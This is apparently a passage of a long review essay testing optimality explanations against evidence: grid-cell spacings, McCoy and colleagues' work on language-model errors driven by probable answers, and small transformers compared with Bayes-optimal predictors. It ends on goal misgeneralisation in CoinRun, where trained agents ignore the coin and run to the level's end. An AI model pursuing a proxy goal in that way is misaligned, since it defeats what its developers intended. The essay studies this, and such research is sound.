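
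The ratio also depends on Wei and colleagues' assumption that the brain uses the coarser modules to resolve the ambiguity in each finer one. In a rival scheme, the spacings are similar and have no common multiple within any useful range, so the brain can identify a position by comparing all the modules at once. Wei and colleagues' assumption has some independent support. Each part of the hippocampus receives signals from only a limited part of the entorhinal cortex, which would make it difficult to compare every module, and recorded spacings differ considerably in size.

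Other theories fit much the same measurements. Dorrell and Whittington note that a model based on how grid modules develop predicts varying ratios and also seems to match the data. They think it is unclear whether the true ratios are constant, partly because recording from several modules at once is difficult. Mosheiff, Agmon and colleagues (2017), in *An efficient coding theory for a dynamic trajectory*, kept the principle of efficient coding but accounted for how animals move over time. They predict far fewer cells in modules with wide spacings, and the available data show this trend. Wei and colleagues had assumed equal coverage, which implies the same number of cells in each module. They calculate that unequal coverage would not change the best ratio on a floor if the cells' noise is only weakly correlated, so this error need not undermine their main result.

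A harder test of the theory is a case nobody had measured when it was published. Wei and colleagues predicted that if flying bats have a three-dimensional grid system, the ratio between its spacings should be smaller than in two dimensions, about 1.40 in the simplest version, and the firing fields should be arranged like tightly stacked oranges. According to Dorrell and Whittington, recordings in three dimensions have instead found fields that appear randomly scattered. One could reply that these animals have no true three-dimensional grid, so the prediction doesn't apply. That would protect the calculation, but it would also mean that we couldn't use economy to predict when a brain will use a grid.

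## Errors of language models predicted from next-word training

Researchers know the main objective a language model was trained on, which they don't for a rat's brain, so they can reason forwards from it to the model's behaviour. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues used Anderson's rational analysis in this way to predict a model's errors. Autoregression means predicting each word from the words before it. They compare these errors to human back pain. Our spines evolved from those of ancestors that walked on four legs, and standing upright strains them. Similarly, people ask language models to do sums and decode messages, but the models were trained mostly to predict internet text.

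McCoy and colleagues predicted that a language model would do better when the correct answer is probable text, even in tasks that have nothing to do with probability. They also expected it to do better at common tasks than at equally complex rare ones. They thought improbable inputs would sometimes cause errors too, but less often than improbable answers.

### Why probable answers should be easier

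Suppose a language model gives the output it considers most probable for a given input. *P*(input) is the same for every candidate answer, so by Bayes's theorem the most probable answer is the one that maximises

*P*(input given output) × *P*(output)

The likelihood is *P*(input given output), and the prior, *P*(output), is how probable the output is as a piece of text, regardless of the input.

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, *own* becomes *bja* and *owl* becomes *bjy*. The likelihood of the message *bjy* is 1 if the original word is *owl* and 0 if it is any other word. An exact predictor would therefore answer *owl*, however strange that was in context. To predict errors here from the training objective, we must also assume that training leaves the model's estimates of the likelihood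 slightly wrong.

One test sentence is a question about whether some people are building a bridge of their *owl*. The table shows what happens as the estimates get worse, assuming, for illustration, that *own* has a prior of 0.5 in this position and *owl* has a prior of 0.0005, and ignoring all other words.

| Estimated *P*(*bjy* given *owl*) | Estimated *P*(*bjy* given *own*) | Resulting probability of *owl* |
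|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 91% |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 8% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3% |

In the third row, the estimates still favour the right word by 90 to 1, but the prior favours the wrong one by 1,000 to 1. If the message had been *bja*, equally poor estimates would have done no harm, because the prior would have favoured the right word, *own*. Even with likelihoods of 0.3 for *own* and 0.1 for the wrong word, the predictor would give *own* a probability of 99.97%.

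Relying on the prior is sensible for a predictor with noisy estimates, because most of the text it processes is probable. It leads to errors when an experimenter picks improbable text, much as the pigeons' preference put them at a disadvantage in a cage. McCoy and colleagues describe the problem a language model has to solve, at Marr's computational level. They don't claim that the model stores a prior and a likelihood and multiplies them.

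The prediction about rare tasks follows from the same argument. A model that has seen few examples of a task will have noisier estimates of the likelihood, so the prior will have more influence. Improbable inputs should matter less because networks can usually handle new inputs that resemble familiar ones.

### The tests on GPT-4

McCoy and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. Most of the tasks have a simple rule that works equally well for any words, such as reversing a list or joining the first letters of words into an acronym.

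The high-probability answers were 100 sentences from an online news service. Replacing some of their words with unlikely but grammatical ones produced the medium-probability set, which included sentences such as "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" Shuffling the words of these altered sentences, with the first and last left in place, produced the low-probability set. The acronym task used common and rare words as answers instead.

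| Task | GPT-4, high-probability answer | GPT-4, low-probability answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Translating Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
| Swapping each article with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Forming an acronym | 76% | 67% |

In the article task, the input and the answer are nearly the same text, so it is hard to tell which one caused the difference. The rot-13 comparison separates their effects better because the encoded messages were about equally improbable in every set.

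These scores exaggerate the size of the effect, since one wrong word makes a whole sentence count as wrong. If a model decodes each word correctly 94.5% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get 51% of 12-word sentences right. At 84.4% per word, it will get 13% right. A moderate difference in accuracy per word could therefore produce the gap in the first row.

The content of the errors is better evidence for the explanation. McCoy and colleagues changed one word in each news sentence to a similar but implausible word, so that they could predict the wrong answer itself, not only the failure. Both models restored the plausible word more often than they gave the correct one. For example, GPT-4 changed a plan to collaborate with *otters* into a plan to collaborate with *others*. GPT-4 could hardly decode a shift of 10, and its answers there were often well-known sayings. It decoded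 a sentence about a university professor as the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. We would expect this from the last row of the toy example, where the input has little influence on the answer.

Some errors don't fit the simplest version of the account. With a shift of 2, GPT-4 decoded *decision* as *decryption*, a much rarer word in ordinary text. The instructions had mentioned ciphers, which probably made related words more likely. The relevant prior is therefore the answer's probability given those instructions, which is harder to estimate than its overall frequency.

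Improbable inputs had less effect, as predicted. When GPT-4 encoded sentences into rot-13, its accuracy fell from 21% for probable sentences to 11% for improbable ones. The main exception was the task of giving a public figure's birthday. No rule connects a name to a date, so the model needs training data that includes that person's birthday.

### Common and rare versions of a task

Shift ciphers provide a good test of how task frequency affects accuracy, because every shift requires the same operation. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It scored at least 50% on shifts of 1, 3 and 13, and below 3% on all the others. Those three shifts were also the most common in C4, a public collection of web text. However, a shift of 13 is by far the most common of the three, and GPT-4 did better on the other two. C4 is only a stand-in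 for GPT-4's undisclosed training data, which may explain the mismatch.

Pig Latin is a children's code that moves the consonants at the start of a word to the end and adds *-ay*, so *frog* becomes *ogfray*. Its variants differ only in the syllable they add to words that begin with a vowel. GPT-4 was 42% accurate on the most common variant and 23% accurate on a rare one.

McCoy and colleagues used sorting to test whether rare versions of a task are simply harder. Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 scored 80% on the first and 32% on the second. Sorting backwards is not difficult in itself, since GPT-4 scored 82% for ascending order and 80% for descending order with numbers, where the two directions are about equally common in text.

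GPT-4 was better at multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, than at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31. Telling it that the first calculation was a temperature conversion improved its accuracy, as one would expect if it had learned the calculation from sources such as weather reports. But an uninformative sentence saying that it had to return an answer based on an input also improved its accuracy, which the account does not predict.

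*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. All the models except Gemini did noticeably better at a shift of 13 than at neighbouring shifts. Claude 3 also did well on some rare shifts, so it seems to have learned a more general method of decoding. The probability of the answer still had a significant effect on nearly every model and task.

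### Does training a model to reason remove the effect?

In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to solve problems by writing out its working, called a chain of thought, before the answer. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on it in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*.

o1 did much better than GPT-4 on rare tasks. At forming acronyms from the second letters of words, GPT-4 scored 3% and o1 scored 99.9%, almost the same as o1's 100% for first letters. Across five pairs of tasks, o1 did about equally well on the common and rare versions. Its accuracy still depended on the probability of the answer, rising on the cipher task from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable.

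Scores near 100% can hide a difference in difficulty, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with *i*, o1 was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. When the answers to the ciphers were less probable, it did better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12. They also counted the tokens in o1's hidden chains of thought. It used far more tokens for second-letter acronyms than for first-letter ones, although the scores were nearly equal, and far more for the rare cipher than for the common one. For the other three pairs of tasks, the counts were about the same.

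McCoy and colleagues concluded that a full account of a model's behaviour must consider every kind of optimisation the model has gone through. On this view, o1 does well on rare tasks because it was trained to reason, and remains sensitive to probability because it was probably also trained heavily on next-word prediction. This is plausible, but it makes the account harder to refute, because almost any result will fit if high scores can count as evidence for the later training and errors as evidence for the earlier training.

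The original claim was that some things are harder than others for language models. McCoy and colleagues say that any setting with the predicted difference supports this claim, even if the difference disappears in other settings. That is a reasonable defence of the claim that the effect exists, but it is too generous as a test of how much next-word training explains, because the settings without a difference matter just as much for that.

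### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

GPT-4 and the first o1 are now old models, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. Most of the more recent evidence comes from studies with other aims, so it tests the explanation less directly.

*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) tests models on shift ciphers with both natural and random text. At a shift of 12, GPT-4o got at best 36% of the natural texts exactly right and 20% of the random ones. When asked to shift "udnler coptzh" back by three letters, it gave "ranker zlmqwe" instead of "rakibo zlmqwe". This error, in which a real word replaced a meaningless string, looks much like *otters* becoming *others*.

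With harder ciphers, models have also given stock phrases instead of the right answer. In *CipherBank* (2025), a benchmark that tested models including the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, one failed decryption turned a police officer's record into an address at 123 Main St, New York. In *Rashid* (2026), a model asked to identify the language of a text in an unknown cipher consistently guessed English when the language was Hindi, Telugu, Turkish or French. English is a good guess for a system trained on the internet if it can't use the text itself, but the model often recognised Polish.

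The largest recent difference between common and rare tasks is in programming. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same 80 problems in ordinary and very obscure programming languages. The table shows the best score by any model with any prompting method, some of which let the model run its program and correct mistakes.

| Language | Public code repositories tagged with it | Best score |
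|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% |

Sharma and Chopra attribute the gap mainly to unfamiliarity, but the inventors of these languages deliberately made them awkward. Brainfuck has eight commands, and a Whitespace program contains only spaces, tabs and line breaks. Human programmers would struggle with these languages too. The scores also don't follow the number of repositories among the five obscure languages. Befunge-98 is rarer than Whitespace, but the best model solved nine problems in it and none in Whitespace.

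A 2023 experiment by Wu and colleagues separates rarity from difficulty better. They asked models to work out what Python code would do if it numbered list items from one instead of zero. The models did worse, even though counting from one is no harder. Repeating this kind of test on current models would provide much better evidence about the effect of task frequency than adding more obscure languages.

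### Objective, data or architecture

The phrase "embers of autoregression" suggests that the errors come from predicting words in order. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that other objectives would probably have the same effects. Any system that models the probability of text would probably favour probable answers, and any system that learns from statistics would probably do better at tasks it has met more often.

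Diffusion language models help to show why the order of prediction may not matter here. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) explains that an ordinary language model breaks the probability of a text into a product, with one factor for each word given the words before it:

*P*(*x*₁, …, *x*_L) = *P*(*x*₁) × *P*(*x*₂ given *x*₁) × … × *P*(*x*_L given all earlier words)

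A masked diffusion model is instead trained to fill in words hidden at random, so it learns to predict text in many different orders. Next-word training and masked diffusion are both ways to learn the same overall probabilities, so a diffusion model with noisy estimates should also turn *owl* into *own*.

The order in which a model predicts words may matter for other errors. *Breaking AR's Sampling Bottleneck* (2025) describes inferring earlier words from later ones as impossible for standard left-to-right models, whereas diffusion models can do it. This task differs from reversing a list already in the prompt. "Impossible" is too strong as a claim about the training objective, because exact left-to-right probabilities also determine the probability of any earlier word given the later ones. But calculating this could take an enormous number of steps, and a real model may never have learned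 to do it. Here too, the error depends on the model's limits as well as on what it was trained to predict.

The architecture could cause some of the cipher errors, since a language model receives text as tokens, not letters. McCoy and colleagues checked this by asking GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words that were single tokens, and it spelled 99.9% of them correctly. General trouble with letters would also not explain why a shift of 3 was so much easier than a shift of 2, which points to the training data. But this evidence is a correlation. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model that differ only in the number of examples of each cipher in their training data. Training left-to-right and diffusion models on identical text would similarly test the effect of the objective.

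Controlled experiments have isolated the effect of training after next-word prediction. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes transformers, the usual architecture for language models, trained from scratch to determine whether a string of 50 ones and zeros contains an odd number of ones. Changing any digit changes the answer, so a model must use every digit of a random string to do better than chance. Models trained only on next-word prediction performed poorly, and adding reinforcement learning afterwards improved performance, so the poor performance was not a fixed limit of the architecture.

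A model's answer may not depend on its chain of thought. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) compares models trained on worked solutions that state intermediate results at different intervals. When the solutions stated a result after every step, at most 3% of the models' correct answers came after incorrect working. If the experimenters inserted an intermediate result from another problem, these models tended to continue from it. When the solutions never stated intermediate results, the working didn't improve accuracy, and the answer depended only loosely on it. The form of the training data can therefore determine whether a model follows the steps or recognises a pattern. This may be relevant to o1, although its chains of thought are hidden.

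### What later training stages do to the account

In their 2023 analysis, McCoy and colleagues left out the shorter training stage that teaches a model to follow instructions. They conjectured that next-word prediction had more influence because it took up much more of training. The o1 results suggest that a stage's length is a poor guide to its influence, at least on rare tasks.

The training stages are also becoming harder to separate. *BOW* (2025) uses reinforcement learning for next-word prediction. The model describes the words that could plausibly come next, a second model uses this description to predict the next word, and the reward is the probability that the second model gives to the actual next word. Predicting whether reinforcement learning will make a model depend less on probable text therefore requires knowing what the reward measured and which examples the model practised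 on.

Later training weakens the claim that next-word prediction alone explains a model's errors, but it also allows more specific predictions. Suppose a developer rewards a model for decoding ciphers. If all the practice messages are ordinary sentences, guessing the probable word will usually earn the reward, so the model's preference for probable answers should persist. If the messages are random strings of letters, guessing a probable word will earn no reward, and the preference should shrink. Researchers can therefore test an explanation that accounts for every training objective, provided that they make the prediction before they train the model.

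## Small transformers compared with the Bayes-optimal predictor

The Bayes-optimal predictor makes the best possible use of the evidence, given the true probabilities of the possible sources of the data. Nobody can calculate its predictions for the next word of a web page, because nobody knows the true probabilities behind human writing. Researchers can instead train small networks on artificial data. Because they write the program that produces the data, they can calculate the optimal predictions exactly, compare them with the network's output, and then look inside the network.

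Small transformers might be expected to match the Bayes-optimal predictor because they are trained to reduce their average loss. If the next symbol after a given series of inputs is red 70% of the time, a network's average loss is lowest when it gives red a probability of exactly 70%. A network with the lowest possible loss on every series would therefore be Bayes-optimal.

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, trained recurrent networks on ten prediction tasks and four tasks of choosing between two slot machines with unknown payouts. An ideal player balances trying both machines against using the one that has paid better so far, and mathematicians know how to calculate the best balance. On all 14 tasks, the trained networks' behaviour was almost indistinguishable from Bayes-optimal behaviour. The match depends on what the training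 rewards. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that Bayes-optimal agents maximise only their average return, so they are indifferent to risk, and it describes changes to training that produce risk-sensitive agents.

Most later experiments use transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called activations, for each position in its input, and each layer updates them in two steps. The first step, attention, computes for each position a weighted sum of information from that position and earlier ones. The attention weights are never negative and always add up to 1. The second step applies a small network to each position separately.

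Transformers can improve at a task by using examples in their input, without any change to their weights. This is called in-context learning. For instance, a language model given a few English words with their French translations, and then another English word, will usually translate that word too.

### Training tasks and the family they came from

Suppose a network sees red and blue balls drawn one at a time from an urn, with each ball put back, and has to predict the next colour. It trains on only two urns, one with 80% red balls and one with 30%. The experimenter chose these two percentages at random, with every percentage from 0 to 100 equally likely.

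There are now two optimal predictors. A memorising predictor assumes that the urn is one of the two from training, and uses Bayes's theorem to work out which. A generalising predictor assumes only that the urn comes from the wider family. Its best estimate is

probability of red = (red balls seen + 1) / (balls seen + 2)

| Balls seen so far | Memorising predictor | Generalising predictor |
|---|---|---|
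| None | 55% red | 50% red |
| 3 red, 1 blue | 72% | 67% |
| 16 red, 4 blue | 80% | 77% |
| 10 red, 10 blue | 33% | 50% |

The memorising predictor does better on the training urns. It does badly on a new urn with equal numbers of red and blue balls, because it treats the urn as the 30% one.

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues asked which predictor a transformer resembles. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers. The network received other lists of eight numbers, each with an answer. To produce an answer, the researchers multiplied that list by the hidden list item by item, summed the products and added random noise. After up to 16 such examples, the network had to predict the next answer. The researchers varied the number of hidden lists used in training, and tested the network on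 those lists and on new hidden lists.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the network closely matched the memorising predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it began to resemble the generalising predictor. Below a threshold somewhere between about 16,000 and 33,000 tasks, extra training examples moved the network towards the memorising predictor. Above it, they moved the network towards the generalising one, even though the memorising predictor would have had a lower training loss. Training a smaller network for four times as long did not change its threshold, which suggests that the result was not just due to too little training.

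From the training objective alone, we would expect the network to memorise the training tasks, however many there are. Something else must have led it to a different solution, which scores slightly worse in training but much better on new tasks. Raventós and colleagues concluded that Bayesian inference on the training tasks could not explain this, and suspected some built-in tendency of transformers or their training.

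### Fit against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, propose that the tendency is a preference for simple solutions. They apply Anderson's rational analysis to the network as a learner and treat training as a gradual weighing of evidence for the two predictors.

The transformers were trained on three kinds of task. The first was the urn problem, with 8 to 16 types of ball, and the second was a version of Raventós's regression problem. In the third, the network saw a series of labelled items and had to label a noisy copy of one of them. It could do this by remembering the item's label from training or by copying the label from the matching item in its input.

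The same pattern appeared in all three. Networks behaved like the memorising predictor when trained on few tasks and like the generalising one when trained on many. With an intermediate number of tasks, a network generalised at first and then switched to memorising as training continued.

Wurgaft and colleagues explain the switch with a formula for the odds of memorising over generalising. Let η be the natural logarithm of those odds after *N* training steps:

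η = γ*N*^(1−α) · Δ*L* − ln 2 · (*K*_M^β − *K*_G^β)

The first term measures fit. Δ*L* is how much lower the memorising predictor's average loss is on the training data. The weight on this advantage increases during training, but α makes it grow more slowly than the number of steps, because networks learn less from each example than an ideal learner would.

The second term measures complexity. *K*_M and *K*_G are the compressed sizes, in bits, of each predictor's code and data. The memorising predictor has to store every training task, so *K*_M grows with the number of tasks, while *K*_G does not. The exponent β adjusts how heavily the network penalises size.

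Converting η into a probability gives the memorising predictor's weight:

*P*(memorising) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−η))

The model then predicts the network's output by averaging the two predictors' outputs with this weight. If the weight is 50% after ten red and ten blue balls in the example above, the network should give red a probability of about 42%.

The next table uses invented numbers, with α = 0.5 and γ = 1. For 16 tasks, memorising has an advantage Δ*L* of 0.1 and a complexity term of 5. For 256 tasks, Δ*L* is 0.05 and the complexity term is 20.

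| Training steps | Weight on memorising, 16 tasks | Weight on memorising, 256 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | Almost 0% |
| 2,500 | 50% | Almost 0% |
| 10,000 | 99% | Almost 0% |
| 160,000 | Almost 100% | 50% |
| 250,000 | Almost 100% | 99% |

As training continues, fit replaces simplicity as the main influence on which solution a network learns. A network trained on 16 times as many tasks takes 64 times as long to switch to memorising, so an experimenter who stopped after 100,000 steps might conclude that it would never do so.

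### How well the trade-off model does

The model has three adjustable numbers, α, β and γ. For each combination of network size, input length and task size, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted these numbers to 80% of the measurements from 11 training runs and tested them on the rest. Across 72 combinations, the model explained on average 97% of the variance in the networks' regression answers. Its predictions matched 92% of their classifications, and for the urns the rank correlation between its predictions and the networks' predictions was 0.97. An earlier method that fitted a separate weight to each condition would have needed over 900 numbers for many of these combinations.

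One new prediction from the formula was that the switch to memorising would come disproportionately later as the number of tasks grew, and this happened in the urn networks. In the longest runs, of up to ten million steps, the networks moved towards memorising more slowly than predicted.

The preference for simplicity has some independent support, because other researchers had already found that networks tend to learn simple functions first. The measure of simplicity is less well supported. It depends on how well standard software compresses a Python program, and what is short in Python may be hard for a transformer to compute. In three of the classification conditions, the networks memorised small numbers of items more readily than the measure implied. Wurgaft and colleagues got a good fit in those conditions only by multiplying the size of the generalising predictor's code by five.

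β also has to be fitted for each network. Wider networks had a lower β and memorised more, which is consistent with Raventós's finding that small networks start to generalise with fewer tasks. But the theory did not predict how much β would fall.

The two groups disagree about what happens above Raventós's threshold. Raventós and colleagues thought that further training would only bring a network closer to the generalising predictor. In Wurgaft's regression networks with 256 or 512 tasks, training brought the network closer to both predictors, but faster to the memorising one. Wurgaft and colleagues take this as refuting Raventós's view and think the networks would probably switch to the memorising predictor eventually. This is a reasonable extrapolation for their networks, but Raventós's thresholds were in the thousands of tasks, for networks of a different design. The formula also predicts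 an eventual switch whenever memorising gives even slightly lower loss, and the predicted time can be too long to check.

The groups' other disagreement is largely about terminology. A network that generalises from a limited set of tasks is not Bayes-optimal under a prior containing only those tasks, but it may be under one that also favours simple predictors. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore ask under what assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian. This is a better question, but it gives the modeller more freedom in choosing the prior, so the model's predictions for conditions it was not fitted to matter more than whether the network is called Bayesian.

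The model also assumes only two candidates. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a task that a network could solve either from memory or from its input. After long training, the networks settled on an unexpected combination of the two. The strategies also seemed to help each other develop, which may be why in-context learning appeared at all before it faded. An optimality model that allows only pure memorising and pure generalising could not have predicted that combination. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they have not analysed tasks with more than two plausible predictors, though they expect the extension to be straightforward.

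### Probabilities arranged in a triangle

All these comparisons use only a network's outputs. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for the optimal predictor's calculations inside the network.

The data came from hidden Markov models, which move at random between states and emit a symbol at each move. An observer sees the symbols but not the states. To predict well, the observer needs to keep a probability for each state and update these probabilities after each symbol. Together, the probabilities are called a belief state.

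One of their sources has three states and three symbols, A, B and C. Suppose that at each step it has a 70% chance of staying in its current state and a 15% chance of moving to each of the others, and then emits a symbol. State 1 emits A 60% of the time and B and C 20% of the time each. State 2 favours B and state 3 favours C in the same way.

Before the observer sees any symbols, each state has a probability of one third. After one A, the probabilities are 60%, 20% and 20%. To update them for a second A, the observer first allows for a possible move between states, which gives 48%, 26% and 26%. Multiplying these by each state's chance of emitting A gives 0.288, 0.052 and 0.052. Dividing by their total gives the new belief state of about 73%, 13% and 13%.

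Any three probabilities that add up to 1 can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Plotting the belief state for every possible sequence of symbols produces a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next symbol from this kind of source and recorded the 64 activations at each position after the last layer. They used linear regression to find the weighted sums of activations that best matched the true belief states. When they plotted these sums, the fractal appeared. It emerged gradually during training, and it still appeared when they fitted the regression to 20% of the inputs and plotted the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle, so regression alone does not create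 the pattern.

For this source, a network that gives the right probabilities for the next symbol must contain the information in the belief state, because each belief state implies different probabilities. A second source provides a harder test. It emits two random digits, each 0 or 1, and then a third that is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. An observer who knows the first digit should give each value of the second a 50% chance, whether the first was 0 or 1, but must remember the first digit to predict the third.

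The transformer represented these belief states separately. Distances between the true belief states explained 95% of the variance in the distances between the corresponding points in the network, whereas differences in next-symbol predictions explained only 31%. No single layer had this arrangement, but it appeared in the combined activations of all the layers. The network is trained only to predict the next symbol, but doing so well at every step requires information that will be useful later.

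### The limits of attention

A transformer can't easily follow the update rule as written, because each belief state must be calculated from the previous one, while attention processes all positions at once. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out what a single layer of attention could do instead.

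Attention adds up separate contributions from earlier positions. If each contribution depends only on the symbol there and how long ago it appeared, the natural approximation is to start with the probabilities before any evidence and add a correction for each symbol:

belief = π + Σ [*P*(state now given the symbol *n* steps ago) − π]

Here π is the starting list of probabilities, and the sum covers every symbol so far. For the three-state source, each step multiplies a symbol's correction by 1 − 3*x*, where *x* is the probability of moving to each of the other states. When *x* is 15%, this factor is 0.55.

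An A raises the probability of state 1 from 33.3% to 60%, a correction of 26.7 points. An A one step earlier adds 0.55 times as much, or 14.7 points. The approximation therefore gives 74.7% for two As, compared with 73.5% for the full update.

| Symbols seen | Probability of state 1, full update | Probability of state 1, sum of corrections |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% |
| A, A | 73% | 75% |
| A, A, A | 79% | 83% |
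| A, B | 32% | 35% |
| A long run of As | 82% | 93% |

The sum gives repeated evidence too much weight because it counts each A as if the others had not appeared. Its belief states form a different fractal from the correct belief states.

Piotrowski and colleagues found the approximate fractal in the activations just after attention. The second step of the layer, which processes each position separately, then transformed it into the correct fractal. The attention weights also shrank with distance by about the predicted factor.

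The test is more demanding when *x* is above one third. The source is then more likely to move to any particular other state than to stay where it is, and the factor 1 − 3*x* is negative, so an A should raise the probability of state 1 now, lower it one step later and raise it again after that. A single set of attention weights can't do this, because the weights are never negative. Networks with only one set did worse on such sources, while networks with two sets reached the right solution, using one for the positive corrections and the other for the negative ones.

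This is one of the best examples of a constraint in an optimality model, because the ban on negative weights is part of the architecture and researchers can remove its effect by adding a second set of weights. However, Piotrowski and colleagues developed the theory while inspecting the networks, so the match with the first fractal was not a blind prediction. The theory also predicts the wrong sign for the activations at the first two positions, for unknown reasons, and fits less well when a source's symbols are very informative. It does not derive how the layer's second step corrects the approximation.

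### Do matching outputs mean matching computation?

Wurgaft's model could predict a network's outputs correctly even if the network computes them in a different way. A network that gives red a probability of 42% after ten red and ten blue balls might average two predictions, or it might use a single procedure unrelated to either predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues call their account top-down and leave open how the weights implement the trade-off.

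Mikulik and colleagues tried to test directly whether the recurrent network's computation matches the optimal player's. An optimal slot-machine player only needs to remember how many times each machine has paid out and how many times it has not. The researchers trained a separate network to translate these counts into the recurrent network's internal state, ran the recurrent network from that state, and compared its output with the correct one. They also translated in the other direction. The outputs mostly matched, and the researchers concluded that each system could approximately simulate the other.

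Part of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the translated states were often about as close to the real ones in untrained networks as in trained ones. Mikulik and colleagues suspect the reason is that even random connections preserve traces of past inputs, which a flexible translator can pick up. A close match may therefore reflect the translator's flexibility more than what the network learned in training.

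Shai's linear regression is less flexible, and the fractal was absent before training. But finding belief states in the activations does not show that the network uses them, and Shai and colleagues say they did not test whether it performs Bayesian updates. They also cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts the source of random digits perfectly, even though its belief states are not arranged so that linear regression can find them. A transformer can therefore reach the lowest possible loss without the arrangement that training produced.

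Piotrowski's work goes further by tracing how attention builds the approximate belief states. Researchers could get more evidence by changing the activations to those for a different belief state and checking whether the network's later predictions change as Bayes's theorem requires.

### From three symbols to a language

Shai's sources had three to five hidden states and two or three symbols, while a modern language model has a vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens. A source that could produce human writing would have far more states than a model has activations at each position. If large models keep belief states, they must compress them. We don't know what they discard, and nobody can calculate the true belief states for comparison.

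The trade-off between fit and complexity is also hard to apply to language models. Someone would first have to divide the internet's text into tasks, count them and write down the candidate predictors. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that knowing the structure of the data and assuming a nearly Bayes-optimal learner that prefers simplicity may be enough to understand how networks generalise. That is too optimistic for language, where the structure of the data is the main thing we don't know. The directions of the effects may carry over more easily than the numbers. More varied training data should favour general methods, and larger networks should be able to memorise more. Language models' errors on improbable answers are consistent with roughly Bayesian prediction, but many other predictors would make the same errors.

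Researchers can check some consequences of Bayesian prediction without knowing the optimum. If the order of draws from an urn carries no information, a Bayesian predictor's probability that the next ball is red must equal the average of the probabilities of red it would give after seeing that ball, weighted by how likely it considers each colour. After three red balls and one blue, the generalising predictor gives red 67%. Another red would raise this to 71% and a blue would lower it to 57%, and the average of these, weighted by 67% and 33%, is 67%. Researchers can give a large model a series of draws and check whether its probabilities satisfy this equality. A clear failure would rule out exact Bayesian prediction for those draws, but passing would not identify the prior, since the memorising predictor also passes.

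## What reward-trained agents learn to pursue

The small transformers in Raventós's and Wurgaft's experiments could do well in training either by memorising the training tasks or by learning a general method, and the difference became obvious only on new tasks. Similarly, an agent trained by reinforcement learning may be able to earn the same reward by pursuing any of several goals, and these may lead to very different behaviour after training.

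### A coin that was always in the same place

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game, to test how well agents handle levels they have not seen before. The agent controls a character that starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a single coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills the character. The only reward is a fixed amount for collecting the coin.

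In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 of these levels until they reached the coin reliably. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random accessible place. The agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation: an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that matched the intended one only during training. An agent that kept hitting obstacles would instead have failed to carry over its abilities.

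The failure rate alone is hard to interpret, because an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident. Langosco and colleagues therefore calculated how often an agent would miss an invisible coin, and found that their agents missed the real one somewhat less often. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent in the same way but scored it differently. It reached the coin in 59.1% of 50,000 new levels, compared with 55.5% for a crude program that only moved and jumped to the right. The trained agent's small advantage may come from its skill at avoiding obstacles. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it. Armstrong and colleagues were promoting their company's training method, and an agent trained with it reached the coin in 71.7% of levels, but the comparison between the standard agent and the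 crude program doesn't depend on that method.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with a different network and then made the coin invisible. Their agent earned almost the same reward as before, so it can't have been using the coin to navigate.

### Why reward could not decide between the goals

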